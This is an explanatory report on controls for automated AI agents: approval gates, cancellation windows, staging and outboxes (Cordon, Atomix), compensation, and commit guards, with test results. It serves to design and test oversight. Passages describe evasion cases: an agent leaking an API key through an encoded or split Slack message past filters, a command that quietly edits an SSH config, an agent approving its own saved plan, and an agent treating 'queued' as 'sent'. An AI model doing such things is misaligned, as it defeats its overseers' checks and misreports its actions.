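# Two-step actions and cooling-off periods as controls on automated agents

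## What it means to separate preparing an action from carrying it out

An automated agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools on someone's behalf. The tools might be an email account, a database or a company's banking interface. Ordinarily, a tool acts as soon as the agent calls it. In a two-step action, the agent works out the action in full and stores it, and the action takes effect only after a person has agreed or a set time has passed. Databases, card networks and airline cockpits all had forms of this before anyone built an agent on a language model.

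An office agent might be asked on a Friday afternoon to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,800, email the supplier to confirm the payment, and delete customer records more than seven years old. If nothing made it wait, it would finish all three tasks in seconds. If the invoice listed a fraudster's account number, or the agent had misread the cut-off date for the records, the money would be sent or the wrong records deleted before anyone checked.

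In the *prepare step*, the agent specifies an action completely and stores it, with no outside effect. For a payment, it stores an instruction with the payee, account number, amount and date. For an email, it stores the finished message and its recipients, and for a deletion, a list of the exact records. A looser plan, such as "settle this month's invoices", does not qualify, because the agent would still have to make choices when it acts, and nobody could have checked those choices beforehand.

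The *commit* is the point at which an action's effect becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the system can automatically roll back. This definition comes from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for holding back agents' actions until software has checked them. A change to a file commits when it reaches the real workspace, not just a scratch copy. An email commits when it leaves for the mail service, whether or not the supplier opens it. The definition also requires an effect that commits at time *t* to satisfy the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at *t*. A payment that met these conditions on Friday may not meet them on Monday, and a longer gap gives them more time to change.

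### What silence means

An *approval gate* blocks the commit unless a person approves it. A *cooling-off period* is a fixed wait between the prepare step and the commit. A *cancellation window* is a cooling-off period after which the action runs unless someone has cancelled it. The *reviewer* is the person who can approve, refuse or cancel the action.

If the reviewer does nothing, an action held at a gate does not run, while an action in a cancellation window runs when the time is up. The two can look much the same on a screen, with a prepared payment, a button and perhaps a clock. Suppose the agent prepares its three actions at four o'clock, after the reviewer has gone home. With a gate, the invoice is still unpaid on Monday and the supplier may be annoyed. With a two-hour window, the agent has paid the invoice, sent the email and deleted the records by six.

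Whoever sets up the control therefore chooses which error will occur if the reviewer is absent. A window takes less of the reviewer's attention because it requires action only in bad cases, whereas a gate requires a decision every time. But a window relies on the reviewer being there. A window can still be the more cautious choice. If the agent has prepared to freeze a stolen company card, for example, the freeze should go through even if nobody responds all weekend. A firm can also combine the two. It might require approval for any payment above £10,000 and then hold the payment overnight so that the person who approved it can reconsider.

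In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the computer scientist Jim Gray used a Christian wedding to explain how an agreement becomes binding. The ceremony contains both defaults. The minister first asks whether anyone objects, and the wedding proceeds if no one speaks. The minister then asks the bride and groom whether they agree, and both must say yes for it to continue.

Aviation researchers call these two arrangements "management-by-consent" and "management-by-exception". In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, automation under management-by-consent cannot act until the pilot has explicitly agreed, while under management-by-exception it can start actions on its own. A cancellation window is stricter than management-by-exception because it guarantees the person time to object before the action is carried out.

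Writers on AI tend to speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with generative models in software security, distinguishes two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the machine prepares each action and executes it on explicit approval. At the higher level, it acts by itself within limits that a person set beforehand, and the person can veto or halt it. Those limits allow only reversible actions with bounded consequences. That restriction is sensible because an action that goes ahead unless someone objects may have to be undone afterwards.

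### What can be taken back

Actions fall into three classes by what a later step can do about them. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course midway, gives each a formal definition. An action *a* is *reversible* if some inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "id" is the operation that changes nothing. The paper calls an action *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but some *compensating action* brings matters to an acceptable state. An action is *irreversible* if no compensating action exists or if compensating would be prohibitively burdensome. Actions that only read information form a separate class and need no undoing.

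In the office, moving the old records into an archive is reversible, because moving them back restores everything. Paying the invoice by card is reversible at a cost if the supplier will refund it, because somebody loses a fee. The email is irreversible, because a second email can apologise for the first but cannot make the supplier forget it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same range in a single holiday booking, which consists of a refundable hold on a flight, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email.

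This sorting predates AI. Gray distinguished "real" actions, which nobody can undo, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. Compensation is older still. Accountants who find an error add a correcting entry rather than alter the books. Gray observed that an underpayment is likewise corrected by a further transaction that pays the difference.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes. An action's class depends at least as much on the system around it as on the type of action. A deletion is reversible in a database that keeps deleted rows for thirty days, but not in one that purges them at once. Paying an invoice by settled bank transfer belongs in a different class from paying the same invoice by card. The paper therefore treats reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", a promise about recovery that somebody has to make and keep.

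How reversible an action is also depends on whether it has been carried out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of agent action, and its table lists drafting a regulatory filing for a person as fully reversible and submitting it as irreversible, with legal effect. The text of the filing may be identical in both cases. This is the basic case for a prepare step, because an action that would be irreversible once carried out can be abandoned with almost no loss while it is still stored.

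However, *Can You Undo It?* points out that even a reversible action may do serious harm, or affect people, before anyone compensates for it. If the customer records vanish for an afternoon and a clerk turns away a caller with a valid contract, restoring the records later does not help that caller. Mohammadi and colleagues accept a similar limit in their own system, which runs reversible actions immediately. Outsiders can see the result before the system keeps or undoes it, and undoing the action later does not erase what they saw. A sensible control therefore considers both how bad an action could be and whether it can be reversed.

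### The database ancestor

Two-phase commit, which Gray described in 1978, remains the standard reference point for splitting an action in two. It solves a problem with work that spans several machines. A transfer, for example, may reduce a balance on one computer and increase a balance on another. If the first computer subtracts the money and the second crashes before adding it, the money disappears.

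In this procedure, one machine acts as coordinator. In the first phase, the coordinator asks every participating machine to prepare. Each machine does its part provisionally, writes enough to disk to finish or undo the work after a crash, and votes yes or no. If every vote is yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and, in the second phase, tells all the machines to make their changes final. If any machine votes no or fails to vote, the coordinator tells them all to abort. A machine that has voted yes can no longer back out alone and has to wait for the outcome.

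*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the whole problem as getting machines to agree on whether a transaction commits or aborts, with no person involved. A yes vote means that a machine is able to do its part, not that the work is a good idea. If the office agent has the wrong account number, every machine will vote yes, all the ledgers will agree, and the money will go to the wrong place.

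Agents should prepare actions as carefully as databases prepare transactions. The stored action should be complete and survive a crash, and whatever can fail should fail before the decision, so that the commit is one small step. But database engineers want the gap between preparing and committing to be as short as possible, because machines that have voted yes keep records locked while they wait, whereas a cooling-off period lengthens that gap on purpose.

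Gray and Lamport also point out that classic two-phase commit blocks if the coordinator fails, leaving the other machines stuck. Their alternative uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as *F* + 1 of them are working, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one. An approval gate with a single reviewer blocks in much the same way when that reviewer is on holiday. The obvious remedy is a deputy, but the deputy has to be able to judge the invoice, whereas a spare coordinator only has to help settle the result of a vote.

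Two-phase commit also differs in practice because it requires every participant to support the prepare phase. The supplier's mail server has no such phase and delivers the messages it is given. For most of what an agent does in the outside world, the builder therefore has to hold the action in a store, known as an *outbox*, before it reaches the service that will perform it.

### The card-payment ancestor

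Card payments come closer to the office case, because the gap between the two steps is long enough for people to use. When a guest arrives, a hotel obtains an *authorisation* on their card, which reserves the money. At departure it makes a *capture*, which takes the money. In between, the hotel can cancel, or void, the authorisation.

According to *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, the payment for an online purchase that the customer initiates can normally stay on hold for seven days. For payments in person, the limit is just under five days with Visa and two with Mastercard, American Express and Discover. If the merchant has not captured the money by then, the hold lapses and the funds return to the customer. An approval gate has the same default, since the action does not go ahead unless someone approves it.

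Stripe is also testing the other default, in a private preview. Under "automatic delayed capture", the merchant can set a delay of, say, three days, after which Stripe takes the money unless the merchant has cancelled. If the authorisation is due to expire before the delay is up, Stripe ignores the delay and captures early, so a merchant who asks for ten days on a seven-day hold gets less than seven. That rule suits merchants, who want to be paid, but it would be wrong for an agent. A cooling-off period has to be a minimum length of time, or a reviewer counting on ten days to examine an agent's payment could find that the money has already gone.

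Capture also changes how a payment can be undone. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a business can cancel a payment at no cost before it completes, but can only refund it after it succeeds. Stripe keeps its original processing fee, the customer typically waits five to ten business days to see the credit, and the refund can fail, for instance because the customer's account has closed.

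Card networks did not design the split between authorisation and capture to catch mistakes. The merchant, who stands to receive the money, decides when to capture and whether to void. The merchant can also capture less than the reserved amount or, on certain online card payments, more. A firm supervising an agent would want the amount fixed, and would want someone other than the agent that prepared the payment to release it. Authorisation also has some outside effect, since the cardholder cannot spend the reserved money in the meantime. Some payment methods, such as the Dutch system iDEAL, do not support the split at all, so the firm would have to hold back the request itself.

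### Four conditions for the gap to help

A gap between the prepare step and the commit gives someone a chance to stop a bad action and does nothing more on its own. For the chance to be worth anything, four things have to hold together: the action really waits, someone learns of it, that person can judge it, and the cancellation works. A weakness in one is not made up for by strength in another. If each held nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold 0.9⁴ of the time, or about two times in three. (The nine in ten is invented for the arithmetic.)

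Holding an action is a safeguard only if the agent has no other way to perform it. Putting a payment in a queue doesn't stop the agent from making it if the agent also has the password to the bank's website. Related actions also have to wait together. If the payment is on hold but the confirmation email goes out anyway, the supplier receives a false confirmation of payment.

Next, the notice has to reach a person in time. If it goes to a shared inbox on Friday and nobody opens that inbox until Monday, a two-hour window will have closed before anyone reads it. The choice of default matters most in this case, because an invoice whose notice goes unread stays unpaid under a gate but is paid when a window ends.

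Seeing a prepared action is not enough to judge it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires the person approving to have competence in the task, the relevant information and enough time to decide. A reviewer who sees only "Pay £4,800 to supplier" cannot tell that the account number has changed since the last invoice. A list of 12,000 records for deletion has the opposite problem, because it includes all the information but hardly anyone could read it in an afternoon.

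An operator can notice trouble without understanding it or being able to stop it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) illustrates this with an airliner that crashed at Nagoya in April 1994. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that directed the aircraft to climb away while the crew were trying to land. The pilots' struggle to control the aircraft was a clear sign that something was wrong, but they could not work out what. The autopilot's design at the time also did not let them override it by pushing against the control stick.

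For the office agent, a cancellation works if the reviewer's click reaches the stored payment before the commit and removes it permanently. This is hard to ensure in some ordinary cases, such as when the reviewer clicks one second before six, with the payment already on its way to the bank, or when the agent finds the invoice still unpaid on Monday morning and prepares the same payment again.

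## How an agent's action can be prepared without taking effect

A language model acts on bank accounts or files indirectly, by writing a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and gives the values to use, such as a payee, an account number and an amount. An ordinary program around the model, the *runtime*, reads the call, runs the tool and passes the result back. When the runtime receives the call, the action's details are specified, but nothing has happened yet. A builder can add a prepare step at this point by making the runtime store the action instead of running it.

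Cordon, the research system from Chen and colleagues, intercepts calls at this point. It treats everything an agent does for one task as a single *transaction*, so it would check the office agent's payment, email and deletion together before letting any of them take effect. Cordon handles a call differently depending on whether its effect stays in the local workspace or reaches someone outside.

### Shadow copies and outboxes

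Local changes go into a *shadow copy*, a version of the workspace private to one transaction. Suppose the customer records are files in a folder. When the agent deletes the old ones, Cordon marks them as deleted in the shadow copy and leaves the real folder unchanged, so a clerk who opens the real folder still finds every record. If the agent then lists the folder, it gets the shadow version, without the old records, and can carry on with its work.

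Commands are harder to stage, because the text of a command may not show which files it changes. Cordon copies the working folder to a temporary directory, adds the transaction's earlier changes and runs the command there in a *sandbox*, which restricts what the command can reach and blocks the network by default. It then lists the files the command created, altered or deleted, and stores these as prepared changes. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, an agent investigating a checkout fault runs a routine-looking helper command that adds data to a configuration file for SSH, the standard system for logging in to computers remotely. The tool call does not show this change, but the altered file appears in the temporary copy.

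Actions that reach someone outside go into the outbox. The entry for an email holds the recipient, the message, a record of what the message was based on, and its authorisation and release status. It also holds an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same if the software repeats a request, so that a restart after a crash does not send the same email twice. If Cordon cannot determine whether an email was sent before the crash, it records the case for someone to examine and does not resend the email.

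### One check for the whole task

Cordon works in three phases. In the *prepare* phase, it collects shadow changes and outbox entries while the agent works. In the *validate* phase, it checks them all together. In the last phase, it either *commits*, which copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the outgoing actions, or *aborts*, which discards both.

Chen and colleagues use the example of an agent investigating an outage to explain why a joint check is needed. The agent reads application logs that contain an API key, a kind of password that programs use. It summarises the failures, writes a note about the fix and prepares a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is normal for the job, but the message may contain the key. A filter that scans outgoing text for secrets can catch an exact copy of the key, but may miss it if the agent has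 encoded it or split it up.

Cordon therefore records which results the agent derived from which. For the outage, the record is a short chain:

*o*<sub>log</sub> → *o*<sub>summary</sub> → *e*<sub>slack</sub>

Here *o* stands for a result obtained by the agent and *e* for an effect on the outside world. If a chain leads from something secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it, the task fails validation. The rule depends on where the message came from, regardless of its wording, so it would also block a harmless summary of the same log until someone authorised it.

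Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C*<sub>t</sub> stands for the constraints at time *t*, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. *E* is the set of outgoing effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the constraints, all its outgoing effects are still in the outbox, and its local changes can still be reversed. If the Slack message has already been sent, the second condition fails and the check is too late to stop it.

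Because the arrow runs in one direction, a transaction that meets all three conditions is allowed to commit but does not have to. A firm can therefore also require a person's approval or a fixed wait. The subscript *t* allows for changes between planning and commit, which Zheng, Long and colleagues describe in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

### When the agent needs an answer

Holding every outside action is a problem because the agent may need the result of one action to plan the next. An agent booking a holiday, for example, cannot choose a hire car until it knows which flight it has. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, therefore treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone.

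| Class of action | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Hotel reservation | At once | The hotel's real confirmation | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At commit | A receipt for a staged write | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | At commit | A receipt for a queued email | Atomix discards the email |

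In the holiday example, Atomix lets the agent reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately and passes back the providers' real confirmations, but it holds back the email to the traveller. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the other reservations, starting with those that depend on earlier ones, and deletes the unsent email.

Atomix generates the "queued" receipt itself so that the agent can keep working, but the mail service has not yet received anything. This is harmless if nothing later in the task depends on the email. But if the email asks the supplier a question, no answer can arrive until the email is released, and an agent that takes "queued" to mean "sent" could tell its user that the supplier has the message. Atomix reports the real outcome of the whole transaction at the end. Until then, a builder has to make sure the agent can distinguish a prepared action from a completed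 one.

In Atomix, the program that coordinates the agents marks a transaction as complete, or *seals* it, once every call has returned or been cancelled. If the agent tries to add another action afterwards, Atomix aborts the transaction. Otherwise the agent could add a payment after the check.

Several agents may be working on the same booking, so Atomix puts their transactions in order. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*), and each resource *r*, such as a hotel reservation, has a counter called its *frontier*. The counter reaches a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches the resource has finished. A transaction can commit when

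frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it has read or may change.

Suppose transaction 7 is changing the hotel dates and transaction 8 has prepared an email that quotes them. The email has to wait for transaction 7 to finish. If the dates change, Atomix aborts transaction 8 and has the agent try again with the new ones. The wait lasts only as long as the earlier work takes, and no person is involved. But a builder can add another test just before commit, which would be a natural place for an approval gate.

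### How well the two systems did in tests

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent ends up doing something harmful. The workflows covered six areas, including coding, office work and customer support, and the agent ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without staging, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Cordon stopped it in every case, while adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters, stopped it before it took effect in 14, detected it only after the damage in five and missed it in 26.

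Chen and colleagues built the test cases around five kinds of risk that Cordon's own rules cover: writes to sensitive files, the same writes hidden inside commands, messages containing secrets, commands that send out derived secrets, and mass deletions. The results are therefore good evidence that joint checking catches the failures it was designed for, but little evidence of how often it would catch others. The comparison with older defences is also narrow, because each case set one type of defence against one type of risk, whereas a careful firm would run several defences at once.

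Cordon did little harm to the agent's ordinary work. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon. In the 45 risky workflows, a policy of approving everything raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, though a person who read a list of deletions before approving it would add more time than that. A policy of rejecting risky actions cut the average to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped sooner.

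Mohammadi and colleagues mainly tested how Atomix handles tool failures. They ran an agent based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on retail tasks from τ-bench and injected faults at random. In the most awkward type of fault, the tool does its work but the reply gets lost, so the agent cannot tell whether to try again. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent finished it and left no duplicate or stray effects.

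When every call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix achieved clean success in 57% of tasks. Six of the seven other systems achieved it in between 0% and 7%. The seventh, *checkpoint replay*, which restores the agent to a saved point and runs it again from there, reached 53%. Each system ran 30 tasks, so the difference between 57% and 53% is a single task. A larger comparison, with 114 runs per system and a 10% fault rate, also ended in a statistical tie, at 59% for Atomix and 54% for checkpoint replay.

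Even with no faults, Atomix finished only six of ten tasks, which means many of its failures had causes other than broken tools. The gap between Atomix and the rival systems also depended on the kind of work. A rival that combined locks with a log for rolling back changes completed only 3% of the retail tasks at the 30% fault rate. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, it completed 48%, compared with 57% for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the rivals themselves as simplified versions of known techniques, and they chose the fault rates to stress the systems, not to match real services.

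The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is much clearer for emails. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 tasks that called for an email but then had to be abandoned, for instance because a tool failed or the information behind the email had gone out of date. Atomix sent none of the emails. Checkpoint replay sent 200, because rerunning the agent resent the messages. A system that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and an agent with no protection sent all 500. In tasks that were supposed to send an email, every system delivered 500 out of 500, so Atomix was not simply blocking all emails. With 500 trials, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

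Two rival systems also leaked nothing once Mohammadi and colleagues had written special code for the email tool. Atomix was more convenient, needing about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with roughly 50 and 30 for the other two. A plain outbox with a correctly written gate therefore works as well as a full transaction system if the only goal is to stop unwanted emails from being sent.

### Dry runs and saved plans

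Engineers who manage computer infrastructure split their actions in a similar way. HashiCorp's tool Terraform sets up servers, networks and databases to match a written description. A careless edit to the description could delete a live database, so Terraform offers a *dry run*, which works out what would change without making the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the description and lists the changes that would make them match.

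If nobody saves this list, it is only a forecast, which HashiCorp calls a *speculative plan*. When an engineer later runs the apply command, Terraform works out a new plan, which may differ from the one colleagues reviewed. To make the plan a real prepare step, the engineer can save it to a file and pass that file to the apply command. Terraform then performs only the changes listed in the file, according to a HashiCorp tutorial.

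Saved plans also carry risks. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* warns that Terraform runs a saved plan without asking for confirmation, even if it includes deletions, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent that is allowed to both write the plan and pass the file can therefore approve its own work. The file also stores sensitive values in readable form, including those Terraform hides on screen. Any store of fully specified actions is likely to hold similar data, such as the account details in a payment instruction or the contents of an email, so it needs as much protection as the systems those actions affect.

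A preview can differ from the result, for example because someone changes the system in the meantime. HashiCorp therefore advises engineers to check the final plan again before applying it. Terraform also will not apply a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved. The HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform checks this by comparing serial numbers.

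A preview can also be misleading if it relies on an outdated description of the system. CloudFormation, a similar tool from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, has previews called *change sets*. The standard kind compares the new description with the old one, not with the live system. In an example from AWS, a small program has 128 MB of memory. An engineer raises this to 512 MB by hand during an outage, and later someone submits a new description that specifies 256 MB. The standard change set shows memory doubling from 128 MB to 256 MB, but applying it would cut the live program's memory from 512 MB to 256 MB. AWS (2025) introduced a "drift-aware" change set that compares the new description with the actual infrastructure.

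The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. If the office agent shows the reviewer a count of old customer records taken from last week's report, the count may match the report and still understate how many records would be deleted. The preview has to come from the live database, shortly before the commit.

Some details do not exist until the action runs. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* explains that CloudFormation marks certain changes as "dynamic evaluations" because it cannot work them out beforehand. For example, whether one resource will change may depend on whether CloudFormation has to replace another. The action may also fail. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* notes that advance checks catch common errors, such as conflicting names and exceeded quotas, but do not guarantee that the update will succeed.

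### Where staging fails

Staging covers only the calls that pass through it. Cordon rejects tools whose effects it cannot observe, but in some cases it only records them as violations without stopping them. Atomix depends on an *adapter* for each tool, which is code that declares the resources the tool touches and the class of its effects. Atomix cannot control a call that bypasses the adapter.

Atomix also has no protection against a wrong declaration. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, Atomix released 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. In a separate test, wrong classes let 17 irreversible actions out in 200 trials. Adapters that listed too few resources led to 66 violations in 200 trials, because Atomix missed conflicts between agents. Adapters that listed too many only added waiting time. When a builder is unsure, it is therefore safer to declare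 more resources and the stricter class.

It is hard to assign tools to the correct class. *Can You Undo It?* includes a register of 536 agent tools, drafted with AI assistance. One of its authors, again with AI assistance, rated 148 of them a second time. Only 75 ratings matched, and in 67 of the 73 mismatches the second rating was more serious. The second rating also contained mistakes, so the mismatches don't give the register's error rate. For instance, the AI proposed classing a browser's search tool as having no effect, overlooking an option that makes the tool write its output to a file. Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change before anyone reverses it.

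An outbox can hold a request to a service with no prepare call, such as a mail server or an ordinary payment service, but it cannot check in advance whether the service will accept the request. A refusal therefore appears only after the request is released. If the office agent's confirmation email goes first and the bank then refuses the payment, the email is false. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) names such partial results as a basic obstacle to all-or-nothing agent tasks.

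Mohammadi and colleagues accept that software above the tools cannot remove this problem. When a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and reports which action went out. A builder can reduce the damage by choosing the order. The email should go out only after the bank has accepted the payment, because it is easier to send a missing email later than to correct one that wrongly says the payment was made.

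Staging also does not check whether an action makes sense. In all 22 trials with invalid actions, Atomix on its own committed them, because they were complete, in order and correctly labelled. When Mohammadi and colleagues added a check of the content before commit, none got through.

### Undoing what has already happened

Once an action has run, the remaining option is a compensating action. Few systems support this well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Part of the problem is that undoing an action can depend on records saved when it ran. For example, a system can cancel a flight only if it kept the booking reference.

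*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this bookkeeping instead of the language model. It logs every tool call with its inputs and results, and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the log to cancel the completed steps, including any booking references it needs from the results, and cancels later steps before the ones they depended on.

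In one of their tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking was set up to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. Each system had three attempts using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. With GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning, all four set-ups failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but none of them could reliably do the simple job of cancelling two flights.

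A system can also compensate too much. In another test, a machine needed for a job had broken down permanently, and the right response was to abandon the job cleanly. When Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits on SagaLLM, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

If RAC cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default is dangerous for a tool that sends money, because RAC would skip the transfer during clean-up and report that nothing was left to undo. The classifier in *Can You Undo It?* instead treats any call it does not recognise as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but fails more safely. Compensating actions can also fail. Atomix labels these cases "unresolved" so that a person can follow them up. When Mohammadi and colleagues turned off the labels and made 30%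 of compensations fail, the system reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean even though some of their effects had not been undone.

Discarding a shadow copy is more dependable than repairing the real files. In Chen and colleagues' tests of failed local work, Cordon discarded the changes in about four thousandths of a second, and the agent could resume properly in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of files, typically left 73 differences behind, and the agent could not resume properly in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git did not restore.

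Undoing an agent's action becomes riskier once other people have started working on the result. *Can You Undo It?* tested eight cases in which a colleague edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved original erased the colleague's work in all eight. In a Git test, the command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's later contribution from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then matched its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would have counted the undo as a success.

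The safer methods in these experiments checked for later changes before undoing the agent's edit. If the agent and the colleague had edited different paragraphs, a merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If both had edited the same line, the software left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

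## Making sure that what runs is what was approved

Other people's changes can cause trouble before an action runs as well as after it. Suppose a manager approves the £4,800 payment on Friday afternoon and the firm holds it until Monday morning. Over the weekend, a fault or an intruder may alter the account number in the stored instruction, so the payment that runs differs from the one the manager saw. Or the instruction may stay unchanged while a colleague pays the same invoice by card.

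The two problems need different remedies. Software can detect an altered payment by comparing it with the one the manager approved, however long ago the approval was given. This comparison can't detect the duplicate payment, because only the circumstances have changed. The manager's approval is now a *stale approval*, one given for circumstances that no longer hold at the time of commit. To catch it, the firm needs a *commit guard*, a check at the moment of commit that the action is still safe and allowed.

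### Why waiting makes approvals go stale

A simple formula gives the extra risk that comes with a longer wait. Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per hour. If a wait of *T* hours is cut into *n* short slices, the chance of a change in each slice is about *rT*/*n*. The chance that every slice passes without one is (1 − *rT*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−*rT*</sup> as the slices get shorter. Therefore

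P(at least one relevant change) = 1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>

If changes occur at an illustrative rate of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one change during the wait is about 18% for a two-hour wait, 55% for eight hours and 91% for 24 hours. To keep that chance below 5%, the wait could last no more than about half an hour.

The rate depends on the action. It may be tiny for a single invoice from a regular supplier, but it can be high for a long list, because the rates of the items add up. Suppose the agent has prepared 12,000 customer records for deletion, and each customer would get back in touch once in ten years on average. Somebody on the list then becomes active again about every seven hours, and after a 24-hour wait there is a 96% chance that at least one record should no longer be deleted. Real changes cluster in working hours, so waiting overnight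 is safer than the formula suggests, and waiting through a busy morning is riskier.

One remedy is to ask for approval at the end of the wait instead of the beginning, so that only minutes pass between the decision and the commit. This doesn't help with a cancellation window, where perhaps nobody looks at the action again, so software has to check it.

### Three commit guards

Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to compare commit guards for agents. In their main example, an agent is about to promote a *snapshot*, a saved copy of some data. When the agent reads the snapshot's record, the data has passed validation but has not been promoted, policy allows the promotion, and the record is at version 17. The version number goes up whenever the record changes. Another program then makes a change before the agent's write goes through.

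The simplest guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it only if the snapshot's own record has a new version number. The third, which Zheng and colleagues call a predicate guard, rechecks the safety condition regardless of version numbers: the data has passed validation and is intact, the snapshot has not yet been promoted, and policy allows the promotion.

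| Change before the write | Still safe to promote? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails, version 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit marker changes, version 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, still version 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations of this kind, such as restarting a job, deleting a file and granting someone access. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models, then replayed the same proposals under each guard, so that any difference came from the guards. They also ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, using scripted proposals and a second program timed to make its change at the worst possible moment.

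With the timing forced in this way, 45.5% of unguarded writes were unsafe. The rate was the same for a program that read the record, checked it and then wrote in a separate step, because the change came after the check. Five of the eleven test conditions contained a harmful change, so 45.5% means that every harmful change led to an unsafe write. This rate does not measure how often an agent would meet such a change in ordinary work.

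The separate check did far better when the changes came at random moments, letting through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Without a guard, 66% of writes were unsafe in one busy setting. Even a crude check just before the commit therefore removes most of the danger. Combining the check and the write into a single database operation removes the rest, and with the condition guard that operation typically took 0.19 milliseconds.

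All three guards worked this way, and none let through an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted trials. But of the 1,600 trials with a harmless change, the any-change guard blocked all, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none.

Needless blocks matter more as the wait gets longer. For a version guard, *r* in the formula counts every edit to the record, even trivial ones. If clerks edit a supplier's record once an hour, a version guard will almost certainly block a payment to that supplier after a one-day wait, and someone will have to approve it again. In the random-timing tests, the version guard's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

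### What the condition leaves out

The condition guard pays for this precision by checking only the facts that someone thought to write down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards outside the written conditions:

- someone starts using a file that the agent is about to delete
- the approval for an access grant expires
- someone promotes a newer snapshot first
- another replacement of the same password or key is already under way
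- the computing quota runs out before the agent adds capacity to a job

The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The other two guards caught three of them, because in those cases the change altered the record they monitored. They missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database stored in other tables. In practice, "any change" means any change the counter covers.

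Zheng and colleagues added the missing fact to the condition for the file deletion and found that this was not enough. The extended check detected a new use of the file if it was already on record when the deletion began. If the new use was being recorded at the same moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. It stopped only when both programs had to lock the same record first, which made them take turns. The lock raised the typical time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, so the hard part is finding every program that can change the fact and making each one take the lock.

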